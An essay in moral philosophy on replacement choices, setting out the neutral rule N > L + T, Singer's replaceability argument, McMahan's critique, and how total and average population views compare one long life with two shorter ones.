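# Replacing the Old with the New: How to Weigh the Loss of What Exists against the Creation of Its Successor

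## What a replacement choice is

A replacement choice is a choice between keeping an existing thing and ending it so that a new one can begin, when the two cannot exist together. Suppose a farmer has a single stall, occupied by a healthy old cow with perhaps five good years left. If the farmer painlessly kills her now, a calf can grow up in the stall and have eight good years there. If the farmer keeps her, there will be no calf. Philosophers have written about such choices involving animals, people, works of art, institutions and whole species. They disagree about whether the old thing has any claim on us beyond the value it would still have had.

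Some of that writing comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories according to which we should bring about as much well-being as possible. In *Taking Life*, the utilitarian philosopher Singer (2011) examines the argument that killing a happy animal is no loss overall if an equally happy one takes its place. By contrast, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it, in *Rescuing conservatism*.

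Many apparent replacements are actually repairs, or could be additions. A vet who cures the cow's lameness repairs her, because the same animal lives on in better health. If the farm had a second stall, the farmer could keep the cow and raise the calf as well, so it helps to check whether there is room for both. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company withdrew its classic formula in favour of New Coke, which was sweeter and had done better in blind tastings. The company did not have to withdraw the old recipe to introduce the new one. According to *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015), customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the new taste, and the company later brought the old drink back with great success.

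It is clear when the cow ceases to exist, but gradual change makes it harder to tell when one thing has replaced another. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines the Oxford college All Souls taking outside money, admitting undergraduates, hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock label. At some point All Souls seems to be gone, with something else using its name, but it is hard to identify the step at which that happened. Minds raise the same puzzle. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, concede that a large enough boost to someone's intelligence might turn her into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was. They add that children's minds change profoundly too, and nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

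### The neutral rule

Suppose the farmer has no preference for old or new as such, and simply wants whichever option leaves more good in the world. Let L be the value the old thing would still have had, N the value of the new thing, and T the transition cost, meaning any loss that the change itself causes, apart from the difference in value between old and new. The cow's past years (call their value P) have happened either way. Keeping her gives P + L, and replacing her gives P + N − T. P cancels, so the farmer should replace her when

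N > L + T

and should be indifferent if the two sides are equal. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, puts much the same test in the mouth of the consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone: replace an existing thing if and only if more total value results.

Suppose a good year scores 10 for either animal. The cow's five years then make L = 50, and the calf's eight make N = 80. If the change does 5 units of further harm, perhaps because the donkey in the next field is distressed for a few weeks, the farmer should replace the cow, because 80 is more than 50 + 5. If it does 40, the farmer should keep her, because 80 is less than 50 + 40. The two options are equal when the further harm is 30.

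Keeping the cow when T is 40 avoids a transition cost and involves no fondness for old things. The United States might stay off the metric system for the same reason, to use one of Nebel's examples. Metric units may be better, but switching could cost more than it gained. To remove that cost, Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie would reverse the road signs by magic and give drivers vivid memories of driving on that side. He thinks many people would then see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current arrangement. Bostrom and Ord add that a transition cost is incurred once, while the gains from a change may be permanent, so a cost that looks prohibitive over a year can look trivial over a century.

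The rule is easy to misapply because N should include only what would not have come about anyway. Suppose the farmer will raise a calf in the stall whenever the cow dies. If he keeps the cow, the next eight years contain five more years of her life, worth 50, and three years of the calf's, worth 30. The total is 80, the same as if the calf had started today. So long as the stall is never empty and every year in it is equally good, replacing the cow early gains nothing, and any extra loss from killing her early counts against doing so.

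L can also be bigger than it looks. Sass describes a historic building that is a fire hazard and very expensive to repair, where a modern one would be cheaper and roomier. A consequentialist can still count the old building's beauty and historical significance as noninstrumental value, which is value a thing has apart from its usefulness for something else. Once the pleasure and knowledge visitors gain are added, repair may be the better option. So a decision to keep something old is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone has departed from the neutral rule.

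A real departure gives extra weight to one side after everything has been counted. Value conservatism, which Cohen defends, gives extra weight to what exists, but one could instead favor renewal. Nobody has proposed the weights below, which only show how each departure can change the verdict.

| How the farmer weighs the two sides | T = 5 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | 80 against 55: replace | 80 against 90: keep |
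| Existing value counts 1.6 times | 80 against 85: keep | 80 against 120: keep |
| New value counts 1.25 times | 100 against 55: replace | 100 against 90: replace |

Even with the conservative weighting, a good enough calf would justify the replacement. The reason to keep what exists is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. Either weighting may also be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord suspect many opponents of human enhancement of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the current one. They grant that those opponents could respond by alleging a "bias in favor of the new".

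### The cow and the value she bears

The neutral rule treats the cow's good years as a quantity. Nebel compares this to mass, where swapping one three-gram object for another loses nothing. This seems right for some things. Suppose a woman picks up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, and at the same moment one of her own $10 bills blows into the stranger's hands. Neither has anything to regret. Money is replaceable, in the sense that another thing of at least equal value can fully make up for its loss.

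The cow bears a value of 50. Someone can care about that value and be indifferent to which animal has it, or can care about the cow herself. Nebel thinks it is a mistake to regard people as containers for a general good. On his view, each person's good is a separate quantity, so more of yours does not restore what I have lost. But he doubts that noninstrumental value is enough to make a thing irreplaceable. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is equally valuable in the same way may have no more to regret than if both had been merely useful.

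The distinction carries over to reasons. An impersonal reason is a reason to make the world contain more good, whoever enjoys it. An individual-affecting reason is a reason to do what is better for a particular individual, for that individual's sake. The farmer has an individual-affecting reason to keep the cow, since five more good years are better for her than death. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, argues that the farmer has no such reason to create the calf. If existing were better for the calf, never existing would have been worse for it, but if the farmer keeps the cow, there is no calf for whom anything is worse. He allows that existence can be *good* for an animal with a good life, because "good", unlike "better", makes no comparison. But an animal has interests only once it exists, so the calf's 80 can give the farmer only an impersonal reason to create it. He thinks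 we generally give such reasons little or no weight when deciding whether to create someone.

Two views about population differ mainly on how much the 80 should count. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, including that of added individuals. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, illustrates this with a world of 100 people at a well-being level of 10 and another of 200 people at 5, which are equally good because each contains 1,000 units. The prior existence view counts only the well-being of those who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the farmer should count the cow's good years but not the calf's own.

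So for animals or people, the neutral rule treats old and new equally only if the calf's future years count in full before the calf exists, as the total view claims. Someone who holds the prior existence view could use the same formula, but N would include only the calf's benefits to others, such as milk for the farmer's family.

### What is better, what is permissible, what to regret

Even if the sum favours the calf, it does not follow that the farmer may kill the cow, because whether an outcome is better is a separate question from whether anyone may bring it about. Bostrom and Ord, for example, ask only whether raising human intelligence would have good long-term consequences, and leave open whether doing so is morally prohibited.

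McMahan imagines a world with a strict population limit, where people agree to allow some extra births on condition that doctors will painlessly kill the extra people at fifty and transplant their organs into patients under thirty. The extra people would have lives well worth living, and would never have existed without the scheme. The patients would gain more than the extra people lost. McMahan still thinks the scheme would clearly be wrong, presumably because persons have a right not to be killed. He does not think animals have that right. His objection to killing them for meat is that an animal's interest in several more years of life outweighs twenty diners' interest in a slightly nicer meal.

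Replacement also raises the question of what we should feel. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel holds that Job has reason to regret the exchange, and it is hard to disagree, since new children do not make it all right that the others died. Sass suggests that if an old building and its possible successor had exactly equal value, it would still seem fitting to regret destroying the old one more than failing to build the new one. He takes this as a hint that there is stronger reason to preserve than to replace.

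The hint is weak because, as Nebel observes, people can reasonably regret the disappearance of a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a footpath without having any reason to preserve it for as long as possible. So regret can be fitting even where there was no duty to preserve. A farmer might be right to replace the cow and still have cause to grieve for her. Another might accept her natural death calmly but believe it would have been wrong to hasten it.

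### Replacing an individual and replacing a kind

So far the old thing has been a particular cow, who loses five years. A farmer can also replace a kind of cow without killing any. She lets all her cows live out their lives, and as each one dies she puts a calf of a hardier breed in its stall, until none of the old breed remains. No cow's life is shortened. If an old-breed calf would have had eight years at 10 and a new-breed calf has eight at 12, each stall gains 16 (96 against 80) before transition costs.

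Nobody is in a position to complain about this choice, but it may still be wrong. Singer borrows two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One woman, three months pregnant, can take a harmless pill that will spare her child a disability. Another woman has not yet conceived and can avoid the same disability by waiting three months, in which case she will have a different child. Neither woman acts to avoid the disability. The first woman's child can truly say that she would have been better off if her mother had taken the pill, but the second woman's child cannot say the same about waiting, because she would then never have existed, and her life is worth living.

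Singer thinks the two women do equal wrong. If so, it matters how the lives of those who will exist compare with the lives of those who might have existed instead, and the prior existence view leaves that comparison out. The same holds for a country's climate policy, which affects who meets whom and so who has children with whom. After some generations, the people living under one policy are not the people who would have lived under another.

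McMahan extends the point by imagining a breed of animal whose genes make it die young and in good health, when the meat is best. The farmer only collects the bodies. Nobody has cut a life short, because these particular animals could not have lived longer, even though other, longer-lived animals could have existed. McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with the practice. He also thinks that a parallel practice with human beings would be wrong, though he admits that he cannot say exactly why, and this gives him some doubt about the animal version.

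Replacing a kind rather than particular individuals can still involve a loss. A breed, like a college or a species, may have noninstrumental value of its own, and if so, its end belongs in L even though no animal suffers by it. The living members may also care about what comes after them, which is unlikely with cows but common with people. A farmer who slaughters the old breed to bring in the new one sooner causes the loss of both the individual animals and the breed.

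## Singer's replaceability argument and whether persons are exempt

A farmer who kills a cow for meat can argue that she would never have lived if nobody ate beef, and that her carcass will pay for the next calf. The defence is old. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote that we are better off for eating animals and that they are "never the worse" for it, because they do not dread the future as we do and usually die faster at our hands than they would in nature. He condemned tormenting animals, because they can suffer, but did not object to eating them. Delon, in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, reads Bentham as an early supporter of the replaceability argument, though Bentham's point was only that death does the animal no harm. The essayist Leslie Stephen added the point about bringing animals into existence in 1896, when he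 wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be no pigs.

Henry Salt, who campaigned for vegetarianism and animal rights, replied within the year. In his *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), a pig tells the philosopher that it never agreed to "purchase life on condition of my own butchery". Salt later named the argument "the logic of the larder" in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). His main objection was that nobody can do a favour to an animal that does not exist. In a 1928 letter to *The Spectator*, *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, he wrote that our duties to animals begin at their birth. Philosophers still disagree about whether coming into existence can benefit anyone. But Salt also had a simpler objection, which Delon quotes, that if a fairly happy life justifies an early death, it justifies almost anything a breeder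 might do to an animal, and the same reasoning would apply to human beings.

Singer sided with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to Delon, Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), because Parfit's puzzles about which child to conceive suggested that an act can be wrong without harming anyone in particular.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument concerns beings that are conscious but not self-conscious. They feel pleasure and pain, but have no idea of themselves as having a past and a future. Singer admits it is hard to say which animals fit this description. I will assume for now that the farmer's cow does.

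When he wrote *Practical Ethics*, Singer was a preference utilitarian, someone who judges an act by how far it satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. A cow with no idea of her future cannot want to go on living, so killing her painlessly frustrates no such preference. If only preferences mattered, the farmer could kill her without replacing her and do nothing wrong. Singer avoids this implausible conclusion by granting that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand. The pleasure she would have had in her remaining years therefore counts as a loss, but an impersonal one, since it doesn't matter whose pleasure it would have been.

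The other premise is that creating a happy being is good. Singer supports it by appealing to the belief, which most of us hold, that it is bad to create a being whose life will be miserable. It is hard to explain why this would be bad if creating a happy being is not good.

If both premises are true, raising the calf can make up for the loss of the cow, as long as the calf's life contains at least as much pleasure as the cow had left. This is the neutral rule with no transition cost, so the calf counts only if it would not have existed anyway. Delon points out that the argument therefore does not justify catching wild fish, since they reproduce without our help.

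Singer compares merely conscious animals to receptacles. If one breaks, nothing is lost as long as its contents are moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist outside a conscious being. His comparison with sleep is more persuasive. A merely conscious animal that falls asleep has no expectations about the next day, and when it wakes it does not remember having existed before. If someone killed a herd of these animals in their sleep and raised new ones in their place, then as far as the animals were aware, this would be no different from the same herd sleeping and waking.

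Even if the argument is sound, it justifies much less meat eating than its supporters might hope. It does not cover factory-farmed animals, whose lives are probably a burden to them. Singer also asks why, if creating happy beings is good, we should stop at cattle. The planet could hold far more happy mice than happy people, so perhaps we should replace nearly all human beings with small animals. A meat eater might answer that happy people matter more, but that answer favours vegetarianism, because crops feed more people than livestock do, except on land fit only for pasture.

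The argument's most uncomfortable implication is that some human beings are replaceable too. Singer imagines that parents can order a clone of each newborn child, altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until their originals need organs, and the fees pay for the next generation of clones. Stephen's defence of bacon applies equally here, because without the demand for organs there would be no clones. Singer concludes that if merely conscious animals are replaceable, so are human beings at the same mental level. He includes newborn infants, and has faced fierce public attacks for it.

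R. M. Hare, Singer's mentor at Oxford, held that replacement is sometimes a duty. In Delon's account, Hare thought we ought to raise and kill animals wherever doing so leads to the most preferences being satisfied overall. He added that he would rather be a trout on a small English fish farm than be almost any wild fish or not exist at all. Singer's version seems to imply the same duty. If the calf's life would be better than the rest of the cow's, and we ought to aim at more good, the farmer does wrong by letting the cow live.

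### Why a wish to go on living might make the difference

Singer exempts persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and to some degree rational, from the replaceability argument. His reason is that most people want to go on living, for example to finish a degree or see their children grow up. Killing someone frustrates such wishes, and the birth of another person does not satisfy them.

The line between persons and other animals is probably less sharp than this suggests. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on Singer's text, describes a cow on her way to a greener part of the pasture. If someone painlessly kills the cow before she gets there, a desire of hers goes unsatisfied, even if she has no concept of life or death. Singer (2011), in *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals*, largely agreed. He cited studies in which scrub jays appear to anticipate the future, and said that killing a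 being with a limited grasp of its future is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing one with a clearer and longer view. If that is right, replaceability must also come in degrees, and how much better the calf's life has to be depends on how far ahead the cow can look.

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer tentatively suggested using the total view for beings that are not self-conscious and the prior existence view for those that are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) recounts that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition and claimed that preference utilitarianism alone could distinguish the two kinds of beings. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, had already argued in a review of the first edition that it could not.

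Hart objects that preference utilitarians still want to maximise something. They let other people's preferences outweigh one person's wish to live, so he asks why new preferences, created for the purpose, could not outweigh it too. Suppose a woman of forty wants to live to eighty. Someone painlessly kills her and creates another person who wants just as strongly to live, and does. One such wish comes true whether or not she is killed, and a theory that only adds up satisfied preferences gives no reason to prefer that the wish be hers.

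### The debit view of preferences

Singer answers that creating a preference to satisfy it is quite different from satisfying a preference that already exists. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. People do take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but they do it because they already want the extra pleasure.

So Singer suggests thinking of each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. If the woman's wish to live has a weight of 1, killing her leaves the ledger at −1. A newcomer with the same wish adds another −1, which a long life then cancels. Even ten thousand such newcomers would add nothing on balance, so the woman's −1 would remain.

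The debit view also appeals to Singer because it explains why we think it wrong to create a miserable child but do not think we must create a happy one. The happy child's debits are cancelled, but nobody can cancel the miserable child's. This explanation also weakens his own case for replacing animals. He had argued that creating happy beings must be good because it is otherwise so hard to explain why creating miserable ones is bad, and the debit view explains this without assuming that creating happy beings is good.

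Singer himself raises an even worse problem, which is that nobody satisfies every preference. Someone who has a hundred equally strong desires in her life and fulfils 97 of them leaves the ledger at −3. It would then have been better if she and the rest of us had never been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer asks us to compare a universe without sentient life to one in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great art, but die with some desires unfulfilled. He finds it obvious that the universe with people is better, and concludes that such lives have a value that does not depend on preferences. He now has two kinds of value, and admits that it is not easy to say what we should do when they conflict.

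Another commentator, Leslie Francis, argued that if an unsatisfied preference is a debit, surely a large enough credit elsewhere can outweigh it. Singer agreed, and said he had meant only to show that an equally good new life does not make up for killing someone. He had not shown that it would be wrong to kill someone to make way for a being with a *much* better life. This is a large concession, because it means that persons are not exempt from replacement and that replacing them only requires a larger gain.

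In the same discussion R. G. Frey, who was sympathetic to utilitarianism, argued that preferences offer poor protection even when nobody will replace the victim. If millions of people intensely want you dead, he asked, why don't their combined desires outweigh yours? Singer replied that every desire counts at the most basic level, including a sadist's desire to torture, but that we do better with laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. In practice, then, you would be protected by a rule against counting certain desires rather than by the strength of your own.

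### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is wrong about preferences. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire matters only if you are going to be alive. If you will be dead by tonight, it does not matter that you would have wanted a glass of water tomorrow. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a novel, gives you a reason to stay alive to satisfy it.

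The debit view fits many conditional desires, though McMahan reports that drinking when very thirsty can be intensely pleasurable. It does not fit categorical desires. We begin life with no desires and acquire categorical ones only as our minds mature. If acquiring one took us below zero and satisfying it merely brought us back, then as far as preferences go, even the best possible life would only reach zero. So satisfying a new categorical desire must be a positive good for the person who has it. If it is good when the person already exists, McMahan sees no reason why it should not also be good when someone has just created her, which means Hart's objection applies again.

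Singer could reply that a new desire is good only because it serves an older, more general one, such as the desire to go on having a good life. But McMahan asks what a good life could consist of, on the debit view, besides satisfying the particular desires one already has. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness.

Even if we keep the debit view alongside the value that does not depend on preferences, McMahan thinks Singer's combination faces a dilemma in protecting persons. The dilemma depends on whether preferences have lexical priority. One value has lexical priority over another if any amount of the first outranks any amount of the second.

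If preferences lack lexical priority, enough love, friendship and pleasure can outweigh a frustrated preference. Singer needs this to be true, because every child will have some unfulfilled desires, and having children would otherwise be wrong. But then enough love, friendship and pleasure in new lives can also outweigh the woman's frustrated wish to live, which makes persons replaceable. If preferences do have lexical priority, nothing in the new lives can outweigh her wish, but nothing in a child's life can outweigh the child's own frustrated desires either. This implies antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to create people.

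If only the preferences of people who will exist whatever we choose had lexical priority, a child's future disappointments would no longer rule out having the child. But a couple's mild preference for conceiving this month would outrank any amount of misery in the resulting child's life. McMahan rejects a purely "prior existence" version of preference utilitarianism for a similar reason: it provides no reason, based on the child's own preferences, against creating someone whose every desire will be frustrated. Singer therefore seems to have no options left for avoiding the dilemma.

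Singer has not tried to find another solution. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) calls the combination awkward, explains that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his publisher's deadline was due, and says that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties". He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian and leaves it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

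The change of theory does not restore the exemption. Delon notes that persons are also replaceable on a hedonistic view, although their rich lives and the side effects of killing them make it harder to replace them without loss. In the neutral rule, L and T are both large for persons. Bentham thought the main thing wrong with murder was the terror it causes in other people, which is part of T, but an undiscovered murder causes no such terror. McMahan adds that a utilitarian theory based on either pleasure or preferences makes persons replaceable if and only if the utilitarian thinks we have impersonal reasons to create happy lives.

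### The non-identity problem and the number of lives

Singer also supports replaceability with Parfit's example of two women. One could take a pill, and the other could wait and conceive a different child. Philosophers call the puzzle about the second woman the non-identity problem. Singer judges that the women do equal wrong if neither does so, and he takes this as a step towards accepting replaceability.

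McMahan objects that this step does not support replaceability. The woman who could wait will have one child in either case, so hers is what Parfit calls a same-number choice, in which the same number of people exist whichever option she takes. Replacement is a different-number choice. If the farmer keeps the cow, only one animal ever exists, but if he replaces her, there are two, one of which dies early. This difference is easy to miss because his stall holds one animal at a time whatever he does.

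Parfit holds that creating someone who will live to 80, in place of someone else who would live only to 60, is just as important as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Each choice adds twenty years of life. Now suppose you can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create an additional person who will live to 60. Each option adds sixty years of life, yet McMahan finds it difficult to believe that the reason to create the additional person is as strong as the reason to save the 20-year-old, and Parfit never claimed that it was.

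A defender of the total view could consistently insist that the two reasons are equally strong, but would need support other than Parfit's example of the two women, because someone can agree with everything Parfit says about them and still save the 20-year-old. The example does support replacing a breed of cattle one stall at a time as the old cows die, since the number of calves is the same either way, but it doesn't support killing a cow to make room.

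McMahan also thinks Parfit's judgement conflicts with Singer's own theory. If preferences carry extra weight, giving an existing person a benefit they want should take priority over creating a better-off person instead of a worse-off one. Parfit regards the two as equally important when the gain is the same.

### How strong an interest in living can be

McMahan rejects Singer's arguments but still thinks that some animals, and some human beings, are replaceable. He bases this view on interests instead of preferences. On his account, the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and on how closely the individual now is psychologically connected to the later self who would enjoy it.

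Memories, plans and character traits connect us to our later selves, and to some extent so does bare continuity of consciousness. In another of Williams's thought experiments, you know that over the next hour someone will erase all your beliefs, desires and memories while your brain remains conscious, and will then torture your body. It still seems rational to fear the torture. A late fetus that has become conscious has only this sort of connection to its future, and a newborn baby has slightly more. McMahan therefore thinks that each has a very weak interest in living.

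He also believes that there is a moral reason to create a well-off individual when the alternative is to create nobody. In 2008 he observed that we tend to give such reasons little or no weight. He now accepts them, but thinks they are weaker than reasons based on the interests of someone who already exists. So when an existing individual and a better-off successor cannot both live, the reason to create the successor can override a weak interest of the existing one. Many people believe that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make life short and poor, the woman has a moral reason to have an abortion and conceive another child. McMahan argues that anyone who believes this about a late fetus should, to be consistent, believe the same about a premature infant who is less developed. Someone who is sure that the infant is not replaceable could equally conclude that the late fetus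 isn't either.

Persons have much more at stake than non-persons, because their futures usually contain more good and they are far more closely connected to those futures. So McMahan thinks the reason not to kill a person will almost always outweigh the reason to create a better-off one.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (2022) reaches a similar position without relying on psychological connection to measure the strength of interests. Chappell starts from the observation that paying for fertility treatment is no substitute for paying for bednets that save children from malaria. He first considers whether death is bad in itself because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, and he thinks it is, but only to a limited extent. If this harm made death so much worse than never being created, it could be better for a happy child who will die young and painlessly never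 to have lived, which he finds hard to believe.

Chappell therefore distinguishes person-directed reasons from undirected (impersonal) reasons. We have both kinds of reason to save a child's life, but only undirected reasons to create a child. Once a child exists, he says, we may have as much cause to be thankful for its creation as for the rescue of another child, even though beforehand there was more reason to carry out the rescue.

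A reader, Vasco Grilo, was unconvinced. He compared a world where one person lives happily for a hundred years with a world where someone lives happily for fifty, dies instantly, and is replaced by another person who lives happily for fifty more. The two worlds seemed equally valuable to him, and he suggested that a single life is perhaps just a series of moments in which someone stops and someone else starts. Chappell answered that, on this view, shooting someone would be a kind of contraception, since it would only prevent a similar person from existing a moment later. He asked Grilo to imagine being in such a world near the end of year fifty, able to save the people in it or let others take their place. Chappell thought there was surely some reason to save them. If Grilo still disagreed, he thought they had probably reached a basic clash of intuitions.

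### Enough newcomers always win

McMahan and Chappell both give existing individuals extra weight. Suppose the interests of someone who exists count k times as much as the good in a life we might create. Leaving transition costs aside, replacement is better when

N > k × L

where N is the total good in all the new lives, and L is the good that the existing individual would lose. Take the woman of forty, with forty good years ahead of her at 10 a year, so that L = 400. Each newcomer would live eighty years at the same level, which is 800.

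| Weight of existing interests (k) | What the new lives must exceed | Newcomers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 |
| 2 | 800 | 2 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000,000 | 500,001 |

When another reader asked Chappell what share of the value of saving a life is undirected, he said he would be most comfortable at around 0.5, but could easily be moved to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Since creating a life has only the undirected share of that value, k is 1 divided by the share. That makes k equal to 2 at his preferred figure, and between 1.25 and 5 across his range. If k is 5, three newcomers would be enough to outweigh the woman, and if k is 1.25, one would. Chappell gave his figures for comparing rescue with creation and does not propose that anyone kill people on that basis, but they show how little protection a moderate priority gives.

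A larger k raises the number of newcomers needed to outweigh her life, but for any finite k some number is enough. An infinite k is lexical priority again, with all its problems. McMahan calls this the problem of numbers and says it is one reason he cannot accept any form of utilitarianism.

Some would reply that there is nothing special about replacement, since anyone who adds up benefits must also allow that it could be right to kill one person to save enough others who already exist. Many people who are not utilitarians accept that when the numbers are huge, yet replacement seems worse to many of them. If a million existing people will die unless one person does, each of the million has something to lose, but if the million do not exist yet, nobody loses anything when the one person is allowed to live.

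For the cow, the outcome depends on figures that nobody has. Let c be the strength of her connection to her later self, from 0 for no connection to 1 for the closest possible, so that her interest is k × c × L. (McMahan says only that the strength of an interest depends on both the connection and what she has to lose, so multiplying them is a simplification.) She has 50 to lose, and the calf would have 80. Suppose k is 10. If c is 0.1, her interest is 10 × 0.1 × 50 = 50, which is less than 80, so the farmer should replace her. If c is 0.2, her interest is 100, and he should keep her. McMahan's account identifies what we would need to know about cows, but his distinction between persons and animals leaves a great many animals somewhere in between.

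### Constraints against killing

McMahan appeals to deontological constraints to protect persons from being outweighed by large numbers. These are moral limits on what we may do to someone that hold even when crossing them would lead to a better outcome. He accepts a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed.

The strength of the constraint against harming an individual depends on that individual's moral status, which McMahan thinks is a matter of degree and depends on psychological capacities. The constraint against harming a person is stronger than the constraint against doing the same harm to an animal that is not self-conscious, and there may be no constraint against killing a fetus. So he can hold that persons are not replaceable but that fetuses, newborn infants and animals that are not self-conscious are, even though they have interests.

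But McMahan does not believe that any constraint is absolute. He concedes that killing a person and replacing her could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, and suggests it is perhaps enough if this is never permissible in practice. In the formula, the constraint adds a large fixed amount to the right-hand side, which a sufficiently large N still exceeds. His position is better than that of a utilitarian who gives existing preferences priority but recognises no constraints. That utilitarian would have to permit killing an innocent person who strongly wants to live for the sake of enough well-off newcomers, who might even be animals. McMahan would require far more newcomers, and presumably more than a modest improvement in the world. But he does not say how extreme conditions must be before the constraint gives way, so the claim that they never arise in practice is a judgement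 about the actual world.

A constraint against killing also does little to rule out letting people die. Suppose a hospital can afford either to treat the woman of forty or to help several couples have children they would otherwise not have. Turning her away would not be killing her, so her main protection is the extra weight her interests carry. If k is 5 and everything else is equal, three additional children would be enough to outweigh her interests.

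## Longer lives or new lives: what theories of population value say

A whole society could face a version of the hospital's choice if a drug made people live much longer on a planet that can support only a limited number of them. In a 1991 paper, Singer asked whether scientists should develop such a drug. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who thinks Singer answered wrongly, describes the scenario in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2009). People who take the drug live to about 150 instead of 75. In their extra decades they are about as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies are today, but slightly less happy than before, partly because life may have lost some of its freshness. Resources are limited, so only half as many people can be born over time.

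Blackford's figures, in Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells*, give each person 5 points of happiness a year for the first 75 years and 4 points a year after that. A life totals 675 points with the anti-aging drug and 375 without it. But two billion people could live short lives in the time it takes one billion to live long ones, so the combined totals are 675 billion points with the drug and 750 billion without it. *Double your life span* (2007), a post on Blackford's blog, quotes Singer's conclusion that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug".

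The totals differ only because the later years are less happy. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, cites research that people are on average happiest late in life, and adds that the happiest people are the most likely to take the drug. If he is right, the drug could do better on Singer's own test. But nobody has studied the happiness of people aged 130, so this part of Walker's case extrapolates from shorter lives.

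Singer later sounded more favourable. Singer (2012), in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years*, called research into ageing a better bet than some areas of medicine that get far more funding, even if its chance of success is small. He also argued that only those who are born know what death deprives them of, which he took as a reason to prefer fewer people with longer lives. That reason fits badly with the total view, which counts a good year the same whether or not anyone would have known she was missing it. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think that the same amount of life is better when fewer people share it.

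### One life of 160 years or two of 80

An example with two people illustrates the disagreement. Ann can live for 160 years, the first 80 at a quality of 1.0 and the next 80 at 0.8. Or she can die at 80, and then Beth is born and lives for 80 years at 1.0. Multiplying years by quality gives 80 + 64 = 144 for Ann's long life and 80 + 80 = 160 for the two shorter lives.

| Theory | Ann lives to 160 | Ann, then Beth | Which is better |
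|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 144 | 160 | Two lives |
| Average lifetime well-being | 144 | 80 | One life |
| Average well-being per year lived | 0.9 | 1.0 | Two lives |
| Critical level of c | 144 − c | 160 − 2c | Two lives if c is below 16, one if it is above |
| Prior existence view | 144 | 80 | One life |

### Totals and averages

On the total view, Beth's gain of 80 outweighs Ann's loss of 64. The same reasoning applies when nobody has to die. *Population Ethics* points out that, on this view, creating a new person at a well-being level of 100 does more good than raising an existing person from 1 to 100.

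The best-known problem with the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However happy a population is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In Ann's case, 145 people whose whole lives were worth 1 each would be better than her 160 years.

Defenders of the total view reply that we are bad at imagining large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. They also have an argument, due to Parfit, that starts from premises many of their opponents accept. Suppose 100 people have lives at level 10. Adding 100 others at level 8, without affecting the first group, surely doesn't make things worse. A population of 200 people all at level 9.5 seems better than this combined group, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So 200 people at 9.5 must be at least as good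 as 100 people at 10. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

Blackford imagines a benevolent god choosing between two planets. One would have a billion people with 6 units of happiness each, and the other six billion people with 1.5 each. The second has the larger total, 9 billion units against 6 billion, but Blackford thinks a benevolent god would create the first, because benevolence is about how well lives go rather than how many there are. Kazez (2010), in *Life extension, again*, finds this persuasive at first, but then recalls Singer's argument that anyone who counts the misery of possible people should count their happiness too.

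Blackford would develop Singer's drug because the people who lived would have better lives. In Ann's case, average lifetime well-being gives the same answer, since 144 is more than 80, although Blackford appeals to a range of values and does not propose a formula. As a general theory, the average view has strange implications. Suppose Ann lives to 160 and Beth can also live without making Ann worse off. The average would fall from 144 to 112, so on this view it would be better if Beth never existed. It can even be better to add a few miserable people than a larger number of happy ones, if the happy people are far enough below the average and numerous enough to lower it more. Population ethicists call this the sadistic conclusion. *Population Ethics* adds that if one person existed in agony, creating a million others in very slightly milder agony would raise the average and so count as an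 improvement.

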